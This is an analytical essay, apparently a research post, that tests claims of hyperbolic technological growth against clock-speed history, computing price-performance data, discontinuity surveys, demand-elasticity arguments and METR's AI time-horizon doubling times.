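Steps that multiply the speed by a fixed factor give a proper test. If growth is exponential, every tenfold step takes equally long. On a hyperbola with returns to research of r, each tenfold step is shorter than the one before by a factor of

10ʳ⁻¹

This follows from the growth equation, in which the growth rate is proportional to Aʳ⁻¹, where A is here the clock speed. When A is ten times as large, the growth rate is 10ʳ⁻¹ times as high, so the next tenfold increase takes 1/10ʳ⁻¹ as long. If r is 2, each tenfold increase takes a tenth as long as the one before.

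Microprocessors took about 18 years to get from 1 to 100 MHz and about eight to get from 100 MHz to 1 GHz. The next table holds the eight-year interval fixed and shows the calculated intervals before and after it for several values of r.

| r | Shortening per step | 1 to 100 MHz | 10 GHz reached | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | none | 16 years | 2008 | none |
| 1.1 | 1.26 times | 23 years | 2006 | 2031 |
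| 1.5 | 3.2 times | 105 years | 2002 | 2003 |
| 2 | 10 times | 880 years | end of 2000 | early 2001 |
| Actual | – | 18 years | not yet | – |

With an r of 2, the value that fits world population, the first 10 GHz processor would have gone on sale about ten months after the first gigahertz chip. If the step from 100 MHz to 1 GHz had taken seven years instead of eight, the wait would have been about eight months. The step from 10 to 100 MHz would have taken 80 years and the step from 1 to 10 MHz 800 years, so the first megahertz microprocessor would date from about 1112.

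The dates rule out a strong hyperbola but not a weak one. The value of r that best fits the actual 18 and 8 years is about 1.03, which is close to an exponential, but the estimate is imprecise. It would be 0.98 if the first 100 MHz chip had come a year earlier and 1.09 if it had come a year later. Chips also came in a few fixed speeds, so the first one past a milestone could overshoot it. In 1974, for example, a buyer could choose between Intel's 8080 at 2 MHz and Motorola's 6800, which Hackaday's *Exponential growth in linear time* (2015) lists at 1 MHz.

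The choice of machines matters too. For all computers, including mainframes and supercomputers, the three tenfold steps took about 13, 18 and 18 years. They got longer, and the best-fitting r is about 0.96.

Intel's PC chips are the best case for the argument. They took 20 or 21 years to go from 1 to 100 MHz and only five or six more to reach 1 GHz. The best-fitting r is between 1.14 and 1.21, which makes the curve a true hyperbola. In March 2000, this calculation would have predicted 10 GHz in 2003 or 2004 and a singularity between 2008 and 2015. Instead, the Pentium 4 stalled just below 4 GHz.

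### What a rising growth rate can mean

The growth rate did rise for PC buyers, but this does not establish a hyperbola. PC chips had been slower than workstation chips and were catching up. A product that is catching up improves faster than the leader until the gap closes, and then it can improve only as fast as the leader.

A growth rate can also rise once and stay at the new level. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts' survey of past technologies, gives the example of books in Western Europe, where the doubling time of production fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. Two exponentials, the second steeper than the first, describe this change without a singularity.

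A growth rate that keeps rising could also belong to a double exponential. Cannon (2007), in *The Accelerating Exponent of Kurzweil's Law*, suggests something similar, that technology grows exponentially and the exponent itself may also increase exponentially. But Cannon gives the increasing number of cores in consumer processors as an example of ordinary exponential change, so it does not support the suggestion that the exponent is rising.

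Many people who see something explosive in the clock-speed record may mean only that the growth was fast. In his second post on the singularity for Princeton CITP, Felten notes that a savings account paying 1 percent interest never produces a "wealth explosion". He then asks whether a much higher rate would change that, using Moore's law as the best historical analogy. A high rate can transform an industry, but it does not make the growth hyperbolic.

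### From clock speed to technology

Clock speed rose a thousandfold between 1974 and 2000, while an economy growing at 3 percent a year would have slightly more than doubled. Its growth rate was therefore never typical of technology, and anyone using it to measure technological progress would need a reason to think that its growth curve has a typical shape.

Denning (2017), however, suggests that information technology may be unique in its ability to sustain exponential growth. If so, a computing measure is one of the worst choices for judging technology as a whole. People looking for signs of acceleration are also likely to notice the fastest-growing measures, which in the 1990s included the clock speeds printed in computer advertisements.

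Earlier forecasters made the same mistake with a different measure. In the 2005 forum thread *There is no "Curve" in scientific progress*, one poster remembered articles from the 1970s that plotted the highest speed humans had reached and used the exponential curve to "prove" that people would travel faster than light before 2000. The speed record for crewed jet aircraft has stood since 1976.

Another poster in the thread replied that individual fields level off, but their results set off growth in other fields, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Testing this claim would require much broader measures than clock speed. If the poster is right, we can infer little about technology as a whole from the path of one field. Anyone who uses this reply to explain why clock speeds stopped rising therefore cannot also cite their earlier rise as evidence of accelerating progress.

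The assumption that the trend will continue has had the clearest test, and for clock speed it failed.

Forecasts based on historical milestones are harder to check. Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reports that an exponential trend would have produced three "cosmic" milestones, in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but that none appeared. The logistic trend that Modis prefers predicts the next one around 2033. The missing milestones are weaker evidence than the missing 10 GHz chip because 10 GHz has a fixed definition, while someone has to decide which events count as milestones. An optimist could count the smartphone or the rise of neural networks.

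### Milestones and discontinuities

The usual reply to the barrier argument is that a trend can be very steep without containing a discontinuity. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress, at the previous rate, happened at once. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention reaches 800 units, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

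The researchers call a gain of 10 to 100 years moderate and a gain of at least 100 years large. They call a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly departs from it. If the earlier trend looked exponential, they measured its pace as exponential growth.

A study of 38 trends found 88 discontinuities, meaning jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, but judged only 20 of them robust. Fourteen of those 20 were also large, and they came from ten events. Nuclear weapons advanced the energy released per unit weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, advanced the speed of sending a message by more than 2,000 years.

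*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 12 of the 38 trends contained a large, robust discontinuity, meaning a jump that added more progress than another century on the previous trend would have. The researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain one, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. Even in this sample, a trend had on average only one such jump per thousand years, and about 1.4 percent of new data points produced one.

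Several trends close to computing, including the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the capacity of telecommunication cables, had no discontinuity worth even ten years of progress. The survey did not cover clock speed, but the same method can be applied to it. At the long-run growth rate of 30 percent a year, AMD's step from 850 MHz to 1 GHz in March 2000 was worth about seven months of progress. A ten-year discontinuity would have required a single step from 850 MHz to almost 12 GHz.

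Passing a round number is neither necessary nor sufficient for a discontinuity. In 1956, the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, set the first official airspeed record above 1,000 miles per hour. AI Impacts counts this as a 19-year discontinuity only because it beat the previous record by about 300 miles per hour, when the record had been rising by 16 a year. A rise from 990 to 1,006 in one year would have passed the same round number on trend.

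The measure is much stricter for fast trends than for slow ones. A 10 GHz processor introduced a month after the first gigahertz chip would not have counted even as a moderate discontinuity, though it would have astonished engineers, because a tenfold rise was equal to less than nine years of progress at the usual rate. Computing shows no such discontinuities partly because it normally improves so quickly.

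More importantly, the reply does not refute hyperbolic growth. A hyperbola is smooth, and at every date before its singularity, the next value follows from the trend. Both an exponential and a hyperbola would produce steep growth without jumps.

In the survey's figures for warships, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest sailing warships and their successors had eleven moderate discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 when measured against a linear or exponential trend, and their displacement had six. Neither had any when measured against a suitable hyperbola. The Great Eastern, an enormous civilian ship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. What looks like a jump can be ordinary progress on a hyperbola. The evidence against a strong hyperbola comes from the intervals between tenfold increases in clock speed, not from the fact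 that the gigahertz chip was no discontinuity.

### How far the evidence shifts the odds

An observation supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the claim's odds before the observation by this ratio gives its odds afterward, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

The starting odds are a matter of judgment. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, so it has a low initial probability and needs strong evidence. Thorstad is discussing the intelligence of AI systems, but the argument applies at least as well to technology as a whole. But such growth has a precedent, since world population followed a hyperbola fairly closely for three centuries. As an example, suppose someone starts with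 a probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, that technological progress as a whole is hyperbolic.

The bunching of the 100 MHz steps should not change this probability. The steps would bunch on a hyperbola, an exponential and many slower curves, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

The tenfold steps could in principle provide more information. Suppose technology follows a hyperbola that ends in 2045, the date in Kurzweil's book, with a growth rate inversely proportional to the years left. Between 1974 and 2000, the years left fall from 71 to 45, so the growth rate rises by 58 percent. If the growth rate of clock speed rose in the same proportion, the tenfold steps would have the lengths in this table.

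| | 1 to 10 MHz | 10 to 100 MHz | 100 MHz to 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 8.7 years | 8.7 years | 8.7 years |
| Hyperbola ending in 2045 | 10.0 years | 8.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Actual | about 8 years | about 10 years | about 8 years |

The date of the first 10 MHz chip is uncertain, so it is safer to combine the first two steps. Together they took about 18 years. The exponential predicts 17.3 years and the hyperbola 18.6, almost equally far from the actual figure, so the likelihood ratio is again close to 1. Clock speed itself did not follow a strong hyperbola, but the milestones cannot show whether technology is accelerating gently towards 2045 or growing exponentially.

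Clock speeds later levelled off because processors ran into a limit on heat, which did not depend on how fast other fields were advancing. By 2026, the exponential in the table would have reached 1,000 GHz and the hyperbola nearly 500,000 GHz. Actual speeds are so far below both that clock speed clearly does not follow technology as a whole, whichever curve technology is on.

If technology were hyperbolic, faster progress elsewhere might have made a plateau by 2026 more likely by bringing clock speed to this limit sooner. It might also have given engineers a way around the limit. The second effect seems somewhat stronger, so the plateau is probably slight evidence against a hyperbola. If the chance of a plateau was 60 percent with hyperbolic technology and 80 percent without it, the likelihood ratio is 0.75, and a 10 percent probability that technology is hyperbolic falls to about 8 percent.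 If a plateau was only half as likely with hyperbolic technology as without it, the probability falls to about 5 percent. These inputs are guesses, but no reasonable ones would make the plateau decisive.

Korotayev argues that a singularity marks a slowdown, and in the Technology Networks interview *Have technological advances peaked* he dates one such singularity to 2018. On his view, the plateau could even count in favor of a hyperbola. Anyone weighing the plateau as evidence therefore has to decide first what the hyperbolic claim implies about the present.

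Critics of singularity forecasts sometimes rely on the plateau too heavily. The essay *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* cites clock speed, the cost of hard drive storage and other measures whose progress has slowed as signs that overall hardware progress is declining. Several measures are better evidence than one, and ten independent plateaus, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.75, would reduce a probability of 10 percent to less than 1 percent. But measures of computer hardware are not independent, and selecting technologies because they slowed down biases the list as much as selecting them because they sped up.

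The essay also predicts that progress will slow steadily as a technology approaches its ceiling, rather than stop suddenly. Clock speed fits this prediction poorly, because its growth fell from about 50 percent a year to 6 percent around 2002 with hardly any gradual slowing beforehand. A fast trend can therefore end with little warning, which makes extrapolating in either direction risky.

The failure of the barrier argument is not evidence that the forecast is false. Suppose the person who started at 10 percent heard about the race to a gigahertz and raised their estimate to 50 percent. When they learn that the milestones fit an exponential equally well, they should return to 10 percent, or to about 8 percent given the plateau, but not to zero. Technology could still accelerate through a feedback loop that played no part in the clock-speed race, for instance if AI systems took over research.

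## Whether computing as a whole has sped up

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that each technology follows an S-curve, but that a new one takes over when the old one nears its ceiling. Believers in accelerating progress can therefore reply that clock speed, which has stalled, is the wrong measure. Kurzweil measured how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, and found that this number had grown at a rising rate throughout the twentieth century. This measure could be much better evidence than clock speed, because it can still be tracked when one technology replaces another.

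### Five technologies in a row

Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers. The series starts with the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, which used electric signals to move mechanical counters. In the 1940s, engineers built machines from telephone relays, switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. Vacuum-tube computers followed, which could switch a current without moving parts. The television network CBS used one to predict Eisenhower's election in 1952. Separate transistors came next, and then integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon and are the only one of these technologies that Moore's law covers.

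On a logarithmic plot, the trend across the 49 machines curved upward. Kurzweil put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he explains that people can see the limits of an existing technology in advance, which pushes them to look for a replacement. Engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes further without losing the vacuum, so transistors replaced them.

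A chain of S-curves can have almost any overall shape. Suppose each technology raises calculations per dollar a thousandfold before it levels off. If each lasts 20 years, long-run growth is exponential. If the first lasts 20 years and each later one lasts 80 percent as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 100 years, and growth is hyperbolic. If each lasts longer than the one before, growth slows, even though every technology has a successor.

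The shifts from one computing technology to the next stopped getting quicker long ago. Electromechanical machines led for about 50 years, and relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors together for about 25. Integrated circuits have been in computers since the 1960s and still run today's AI systems, so they have lasted longer than any of the others. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. A defender could count graphics chips as a new technology, but then the length of each stage would depend on how people choose to divide up the technologies.

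People who accept the chain also disagree about its shape, which is a statistical question. *Moores law over 125 years* (2023) describes the long-term growth of computation as a pure exponential that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars meaningfully changed. Data on computers from 1946 to 2009 also fit a constant doubling time of 1.57 years, both for speed and for calculations per kilowatt-hour.

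### Six measures of information technology

The most careful test of whether computing as a whole has sped up is *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011), from the Santa Fe Institute, a research center for complex systems. It analyzes six measures, one physical and one economic for each of three tasks.

| Task | Physical measure | Economic measure | Technologies |
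|---|---|---|---|
| Storing information | Amount per unit of volume | Amount per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic and optical disks |
| Sending information | Kilobits per second | The same, per kilometer and dollar | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Calculating | Million instructions per second (MIPS) | MIPS per dollar | Mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits |

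Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. The data came from a collection that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published in 2006, and Nagy and colleagues used only the machines that set a new record. Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines on logarithmic plots, which assumes a constant growth rate and independent errors. Nagy and colleagues found that neither assumption held. They allowed for errors that resemble those of neighboring years, and fitted a more flexible curve:

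y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the level and pace, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential. Performance grows at speed βy^(1−λ), which is the power-law growth equation again, with r equal to 1 − λ. If λ is negative, the curve is a hyperbola, and its doubling time falls by the same amount each year. For example, if λ is −0.1, r is 1.1 and the doubling time gets about 25 days shorter every year.

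λ was statistically significantly below zero for all six measures, which ruled out a simple exponential in favor of a hyperbola. Nagy and colleagues also tried a double exponential and a "piecewise" exponential as alternatives to the simple exponential. The piecewise version has one constant growth rate before a break and another after it.

A curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits better, so they compared the curves by a score that penalizes extra parameters:

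BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

In this formula, k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are if the curve is right. A lower score is better. The simple exponential had four parameters, the hyperbola and the double exponential had five each, and the piecewise exponential had six.

The piecewise exponential scored better than the hyperbola on every measure except kilobits per second. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four of the six measures. But the differences were too small to rank the three curves, which nearly coincide over the years with data and diverge widely afterward.

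The choice between the hyperbola and the piecewise exponential matters for singularity forecasts because only the hyperbola has a finite-time singularity. If the piecewise exponential is right, computing sped up once and then grew at a constant exponential rate. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared computers with earlier machines and hand calculation, and concluded that the trend had a major break around the Second World War, when electronic computing began. Nagy and colleagues are wary of treating their break dates as technological revolutions. They also expect the piecewise curve to forecast badly, since a trend that has broken once could break again.

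Each fitted hyperbola implies a singularity date, but the margins of error are much too wide for the dates to be meaningful. Nagy and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic growth would have to break down before its singularity, so they question whether the trends can last.

They also propose a mechanism in which an innovation may need many separate advances and so arrives only when the last of them is ready. Under some further assumptions, the statistics of these last arrivals produce the same family of curves. But the family includes slower-than-exponential growth, so the mechanism does not explain why λ turned out negative.

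### What $1,000 has bought since 2000

The collection behind these fits appeared in 2006, so later computers can test them. Kurzweil's 2001 essay also contains a formula that makes a definite forecast. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is 10 to the power

6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This is a double exponential. Its doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023. For 2023 it gives about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, close to Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain.

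*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) added a recent graphics chip, the AMD RX 7600, to Kurzweil's chart and found the trend essentially unbroken after 123 years. The chip performed 21.4 trillion calculations per second and cost $270, or about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second per $1,000. That is less than a hundredth of what the 2001 formula gives for 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* also finds that computing per $1,000 fell two orders of magnitude short in 2023, even in Kurzweil's own later data. A gap of that size is easy to overlook on a chart that covers about 20 orders of magnitude.

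The size of the gap depends on which calculations are counted. AI chips have special circuits for the simple, low-precision arithmetic that neural networks need, and they do far more of it per second than other arithmetic. The next table uses prices and speeds from the 2023 post and its comments. The speeds for AI arithmetic are theoretical peaks that assume the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero.

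| Chip | Kind of calculation | Per $1,000 | Year when the formula reaches this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | General | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 2016 |
| AMD RX 7600 | General | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 2016 |
| Nvidia H100 | AI, 16-bit | 6.5 × 10¹³ | 2016 |
| Nvidia H100 | AI, 8-bit | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2017 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | AI, 8-bit | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2020 |

AI arithmetic is probably the fairer comparison, because Kurzweil said that his figures from 2000 on assumed neural-network calculations. On that measure, the best chip in the table falls short by a factor of about 13. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two. But Kurzweil also estimated that neural-network calculations were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, so part of any rise after 2000 could come from the change in what is counted. The two H100 rows show the same effect on a smaller scale,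 since halving the precision doubles the number of calculations.

The growth rate is a better test than the level. A former chip designer noted in the comments on the 2023 post that performance per dollar rose a hundredfold from 1997 to 2003, another hundredfold by 2012, and another by 2023. These steps took 6, 9 and 11 years, so the doubling time lengthened from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7. Hyperbolic or double-exponential growth would have kept shortening it.

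Other series slowed down too. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* found that computing power per dollar had risen tenfold about every four years over a quarter of a century, but that the rate over the latest six to eight years was only tenfold every 10 to 16 years. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, which Rieber co-wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended Koh and Magee's data on MIPS per dollar and found that growth was still exponential in the early 2010s. But the capacity of memory chips, which had quadrupled every three years for two decades, doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Hard drive prices fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed factories in 2011. Prices then rose for a while and stayed fairly flat afterward.

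The 2023 post anticipates such findings, attributing the longer doubling times in recent studies to short periods that cover only one technology, the graphics chip, as it nears the top of its S-curve. A new technology could restore the old trend. The post adds that exponential forecasts a decade ahead would have underestimated progress throughout the last hundred years.

That was no longer true by 2003. A projection to 2012 based on the growth of the previous six years would have given a thousandfold improvement, but the actual improvement was a hundredfold. A forecast that assumed shrinking doubling times would have overestimated the improvement by even more.

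According to the post, performance per dollar in 2030 will be about ten times the 2023 level if growth is exponential and about a thousand times if the longer trend resumes. The second figure seems too high even for that trend, though the post describes its numbers as rough. The post's estimate of the current doubling time, 0.93 years, gives about 180-fold growth in seven years, and Kurzweil's formula gives about 260-fold.

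Several commenters doubted that chips could improve so quickly, because transistors cannot be smaller than atoms and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The post's author replied that prices could fall even if chips hardly got faster. Chipmakers could cut prices by accepting lower profits. In the year to January 2024, Nvidia had an operating income of $33 billion on revenue of $61 billion. Giving up all of that income would have let it cut prices by a little over half, roughly doubling performance per dollar, but it could do so only once. AMD earned $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion, so it had almost no room for cuts. Cheaper manufacturing could keep lowering prices for longer.

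Newer chips have not restored the old trend for general calculations. Nvidia's RTX 5090, introduced in January 2025 at $1,999, performs about 105 trillion calculations per second. That is 5.2 × 10¹³ per $1,000, the same as the RTX 4090 from 2022. AI arithmetic has improved faster, partly by using even lower precision. Computing has become much cheaper since 2000, but Kurzweil's argument depends on a rising growth rate, and that rise appears to have ended early in the century.

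### Modis's objections

The physicist Theodore Modis objected to Kurzweil's use of data well before this slowdown was clear. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) reports that the milestone charts in Kurzweil's book are based on 14 lists that Modis had collected. Modis had added the dates to one list, and another consisted of his own guesses. The other 12 lists had heavily influenced both the dates and the guesses. Kurzweil then added the average of 13 lists as a fifteenth and presented all 15 as independent sources.

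This problem is serious for the milestone charts but much smaller for computing. Computers have known dates, speeds and prices, and Nagy and colleagues used every record in their collection instead of selecting some.

Modis also criticizes Kurzweil for judging his exponential fits by R², a measure of correlation. A high R² shows that two quantities rise together, but the curve can still have the wrong shape. A similar confusion affected Kurzweil's dispute with the researcher Ilkka Tuomi, which Rieber describes. Tuomi denied that progress in computing had been strictly exponential. Kurzweil answered that he had used a quarter-MIPS computer costing several million dollars in 1967 and had recently bought a 1,000-MIPS one for $2,000. This comparison shows that progress was huge, which Tuomi had not disputed, but it can't show that progress was exponential, because infinitely many curves pass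 through two points.

According to Modis, Kurzweil finds double exponentials only when he divides performance by price. Dividing a growing exponential by a shrinking one gives just another exponential. If performance rises by 40 percent a year and price falls by 20 percent, performance per dollar rises by 75 percent every year. But if the price follows a falling S-curve, it drops by a growing percentage each year, so growth in performance per dollar can speed up until that percentage levels off.

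This could explain only some of the acceleration in Kurzweil's chart. Nagy and colleagues tested six measures, and growth also sped up in the three that do not involve price.

Modis's most general objection is that a chain of S-curves can form a larger S-curve. His example is the stable chemical elements, which scientists discovered in four waves over three centuries. In his model, the small S-curves last longest near the middle of the large one and get shorter as the whole process nears its ceiling. If new technologies replace each other ever more quickly, Modis therefore concludes that growth is nearing its limit, while Kurzweil concludes that it is accelerating.

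Modis applied this rule to Microsoft's Windows. He took Windows XP, which lasted about five years, as the midpoint, and expected the whole process to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 went without a successor for six years, from 2015 to 2021. In 2012 he also estimated that the number of transistors on a microprocessor would level off at less than eight times the 2012 figure. Intel's Poulson processor of that year had 3.1 billion transistors, which implies a ceiling below 25 billion, but Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021. Computing will surely level off at some point, as Modis says, but his method has not predicted the ceiling well.

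*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to AI. It fits a sum of several logistic curves to the cumulative number of notable AI systems since 1950, and concludes that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and will fade around 2035 to 2040 without a fundamental innovation. A count of AI papers gave similar dates. But any sum of a few logistic curves levels off, so the slowdown is built into the model and the data only help to date it. Counts of systems and papers also measure activity, which can peak while the systems keep improving.

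### Why growth lasted so long

If all growth levels off, computing's long run of exponential growth is surprising. A car that traveled 1,600 miles on a gallon of gasoline would be only about six doublings better than the most efficient cars, and no one knows how to build one. The fastest computers went through about 40 doublings between 1965 and 2015.

Unlike a car, a chip consists of an enormous number of identical parts. Twice as many parts can carry out twice as many steps of a calculation, and engineers could double the number of parts by making each one smaller.

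A faster chip also has to be part of a system that can use it. If a share p of a program has to run one step at a time, n processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

This is Amdahl's law. If p is 10 percent, ten processors make the program 5.3 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast. But many large tasks, such as answering web searches, apply the same operations to large amounts of separate data. Extra processors can then work on extra data, so the total work done rises almost in proportion to the number of processors.

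Finally, growth depends on finding more customers, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years and manufacturers need ever larger markets to pay for the next one. The market for any one product eventually stops growing, but companies have moved to new products soon enough, for instance from desktop computers to phones.

Growth at all three levels can feed on itself, since better chips and more users bring in money for further improvement. This explains exponential growth well, but it does not explain a rising growth rate, and a failure at any one level would hold back the others. In a comment on economist John Quiggin's blog post *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), a seller of image-processing software for printers reported that speeds had doubled about once a decade. Processors had improved much faster, but memory and disks had not kept up.

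### From fast computers to a fast economy

Even if computing kept doubling every two years, technology as a whole might not speed up. Quiggin noticed this when Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him from the United States, as long as a book would have taken in his great-grandfather's day. He could have downloaded shelves of other books in that time. Cutting hair or serving a restaurant meal also takes as long as it did a century ago.

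Quiggin describes two possible futures. Computers might do mostly the same things as now at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to economic growth would fade. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, as it did with photography and music, and make each improve at the pace of computing. Quiggin estimates that technical progress in communications jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990.

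Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. Total spending on computing goes up if the elasticity is above 1, because use then rises by a larger percentage than the price falls, and goes down if it is below 1.

Suppose people spend $2 of every $100 on computing, and its price halves every two years for 20 years, falling to about a thousandth of its starting level. If the elasticity is e, each halving of the price multiplies spending by 2^(e−1). The last column of this table assumes that productivity rises by 41 percent a year in computing (doubling every two years) and by 1 percent a year in everything else.

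| Elasticity | Growth in computing used | Spending on computing after 20 years, out of $100 | Productivity growth of the whole economy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32-fold | $0.06 | 1.0% a year |
| 0.8 | 256-fold | $0.50 | 1.2% a year |
| 1 | 1,024-fold | $2 | 1.8% a year |
| 1.2 | 4,096-fold | $8 | 4.2% a year |
| 1.5 | 32,768-fold | $64 | 27% a year |

Computing improves equally fast in every row, but the economy is either barely affected or grows at an unprecedented rate. Growth stays steady only if the elasticity is almost exactly 1, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge.

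He suggests why the elasticity might be close to 1 after all. In weather forecasting, steady improvements require exponentially more computation. If every doubling of computing power is worth the same to users, the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to the amount they already use. They buy more until that value equals the price, so when the price halves, they buy twice as much. Their spending stays the same, which means the elasticity is 1.

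In chess, Go, protein folding and oil exploration, as in weather prediction, linear improvement in results has required exponential growth in computing power. These findings depend on how researchers measure results, since an extra day of accurate weather forecasts could be worth more than the previous one. But they suggest that computing can progress far faster than the things people use it for.

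Quiggin thought the elasticity was a little above 1, because information technology had taken a rising share of investment. One commenter put it higher, noting that computers had spread from a few government machines in the 1940s to cars and phones. More recently, Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion to $61 billion in one year. But spending can also rise because people discover new uses for computing, some of which they would have found even at constant prices, so revenue alone is not enough to measure how strongly demand responds to price.

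A high elasticity would not produce a hyperbola by itself either. As computing's share of spending approached 100 percent, the economy's growth rate in the example would level off near 41 percent a year, so growth would change from a slow exponential to a very fast one. A finite-time singularity would also require computing's growth rate to keep rising, but computing performance per dollar has grown more slowly since about 2003 than in the years before.

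## How to read a growth rate in a forecast

Several measures of AI have recently grown much faster than computing performance per dollar. Forecasters quote these growth rates as doubling times, yearly multiples or orders of magnitude per year, so a reader has to convert them to the same form before comparing them.

### Doubling times, yearly multiples and orders of magnitude

If a quantity doubles every d months, it multiplies each year by

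M = 2^(12/d)

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the number of orders of magnitude gained per year is log₁₀ M, or about 3.6/d. A doubling time of 3.6 months therefore means tenfold growth a year.

| Doubling time | Yearly multiple | Orders of magnitude per year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 | 0.15 | Moore's law in its common form |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 0.40 | AI chip capacity added per quarter, since 2024 |
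| 7 months | 3.3 | 0.52 | AI time horizons, estimate of March 2025 |
| 4.6 months | 6 | 0.78 | AI chip capacity added per quarter, 2023 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1.0 | AI time horizons, estimate of November 2026 |

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so doubling times that may sound fairly similar can produce very different growth. Over two years, a quantity grows 11-fold if it doubles every 7 months and 100-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

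Percentages are easy to misread when growth is this fast. A quantity that grows 2.5-fold in a year has risen by 150 percent, not 250. The rule of estimating doubling time by dividing 70 by the percentage also fails here, giving under six months instead of nine.

Taking the simple mean of doubling times can also mislead. If a quantity doubles every 4 months in one year and every 12 months in the next, it doubles four times in two years. Its average doubling time is therefore 6 months, although the simple mean of 4 and 12 is 8.

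### The same models, four growth rates

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes one of the most widely quoted growth rates in AI. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which tasks each AI model completes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured in human working time, and the model often finishes much sooner.

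In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The next table shows the doubling times on both task sets, with METR's confidence intervals where it published them.

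| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Yearly multiple, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 |

Moving the first year from 2019 to 2024 raises the yearly multiple from 3.6 to 17. Even with the first year fixed at 2023, the uncertainty interval for models runs from 110-fold to 1,200-fold growth over three years.

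The new tasks also raised the estimated growth rate. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. Lower values at the start and higher ones at the end make the trend line steeper. METR described progress since 2023 as 20 percent more rapid on the revised tasks. The doubling time is about 20 percent shorter, but this means 26 percent more doublings a year and raises the yearly multiple from 4.6 to 6.9.

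*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The doubling time in METR's original plot, from March 2025, was seven months. Readers of second-hand accounts can miss this change, because Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), for example, gives the original figure as four months.

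### One rising rate or two steady ones

The doubling times in the table could be shrinking because the growth rate keeps rising, as on a hyperbola, or because growth switched from one exponential to a steeper one around 2024. In the second case, an estimate that starts in 2019 mixes the two rates, and estimates that start later come closer to the new rate.

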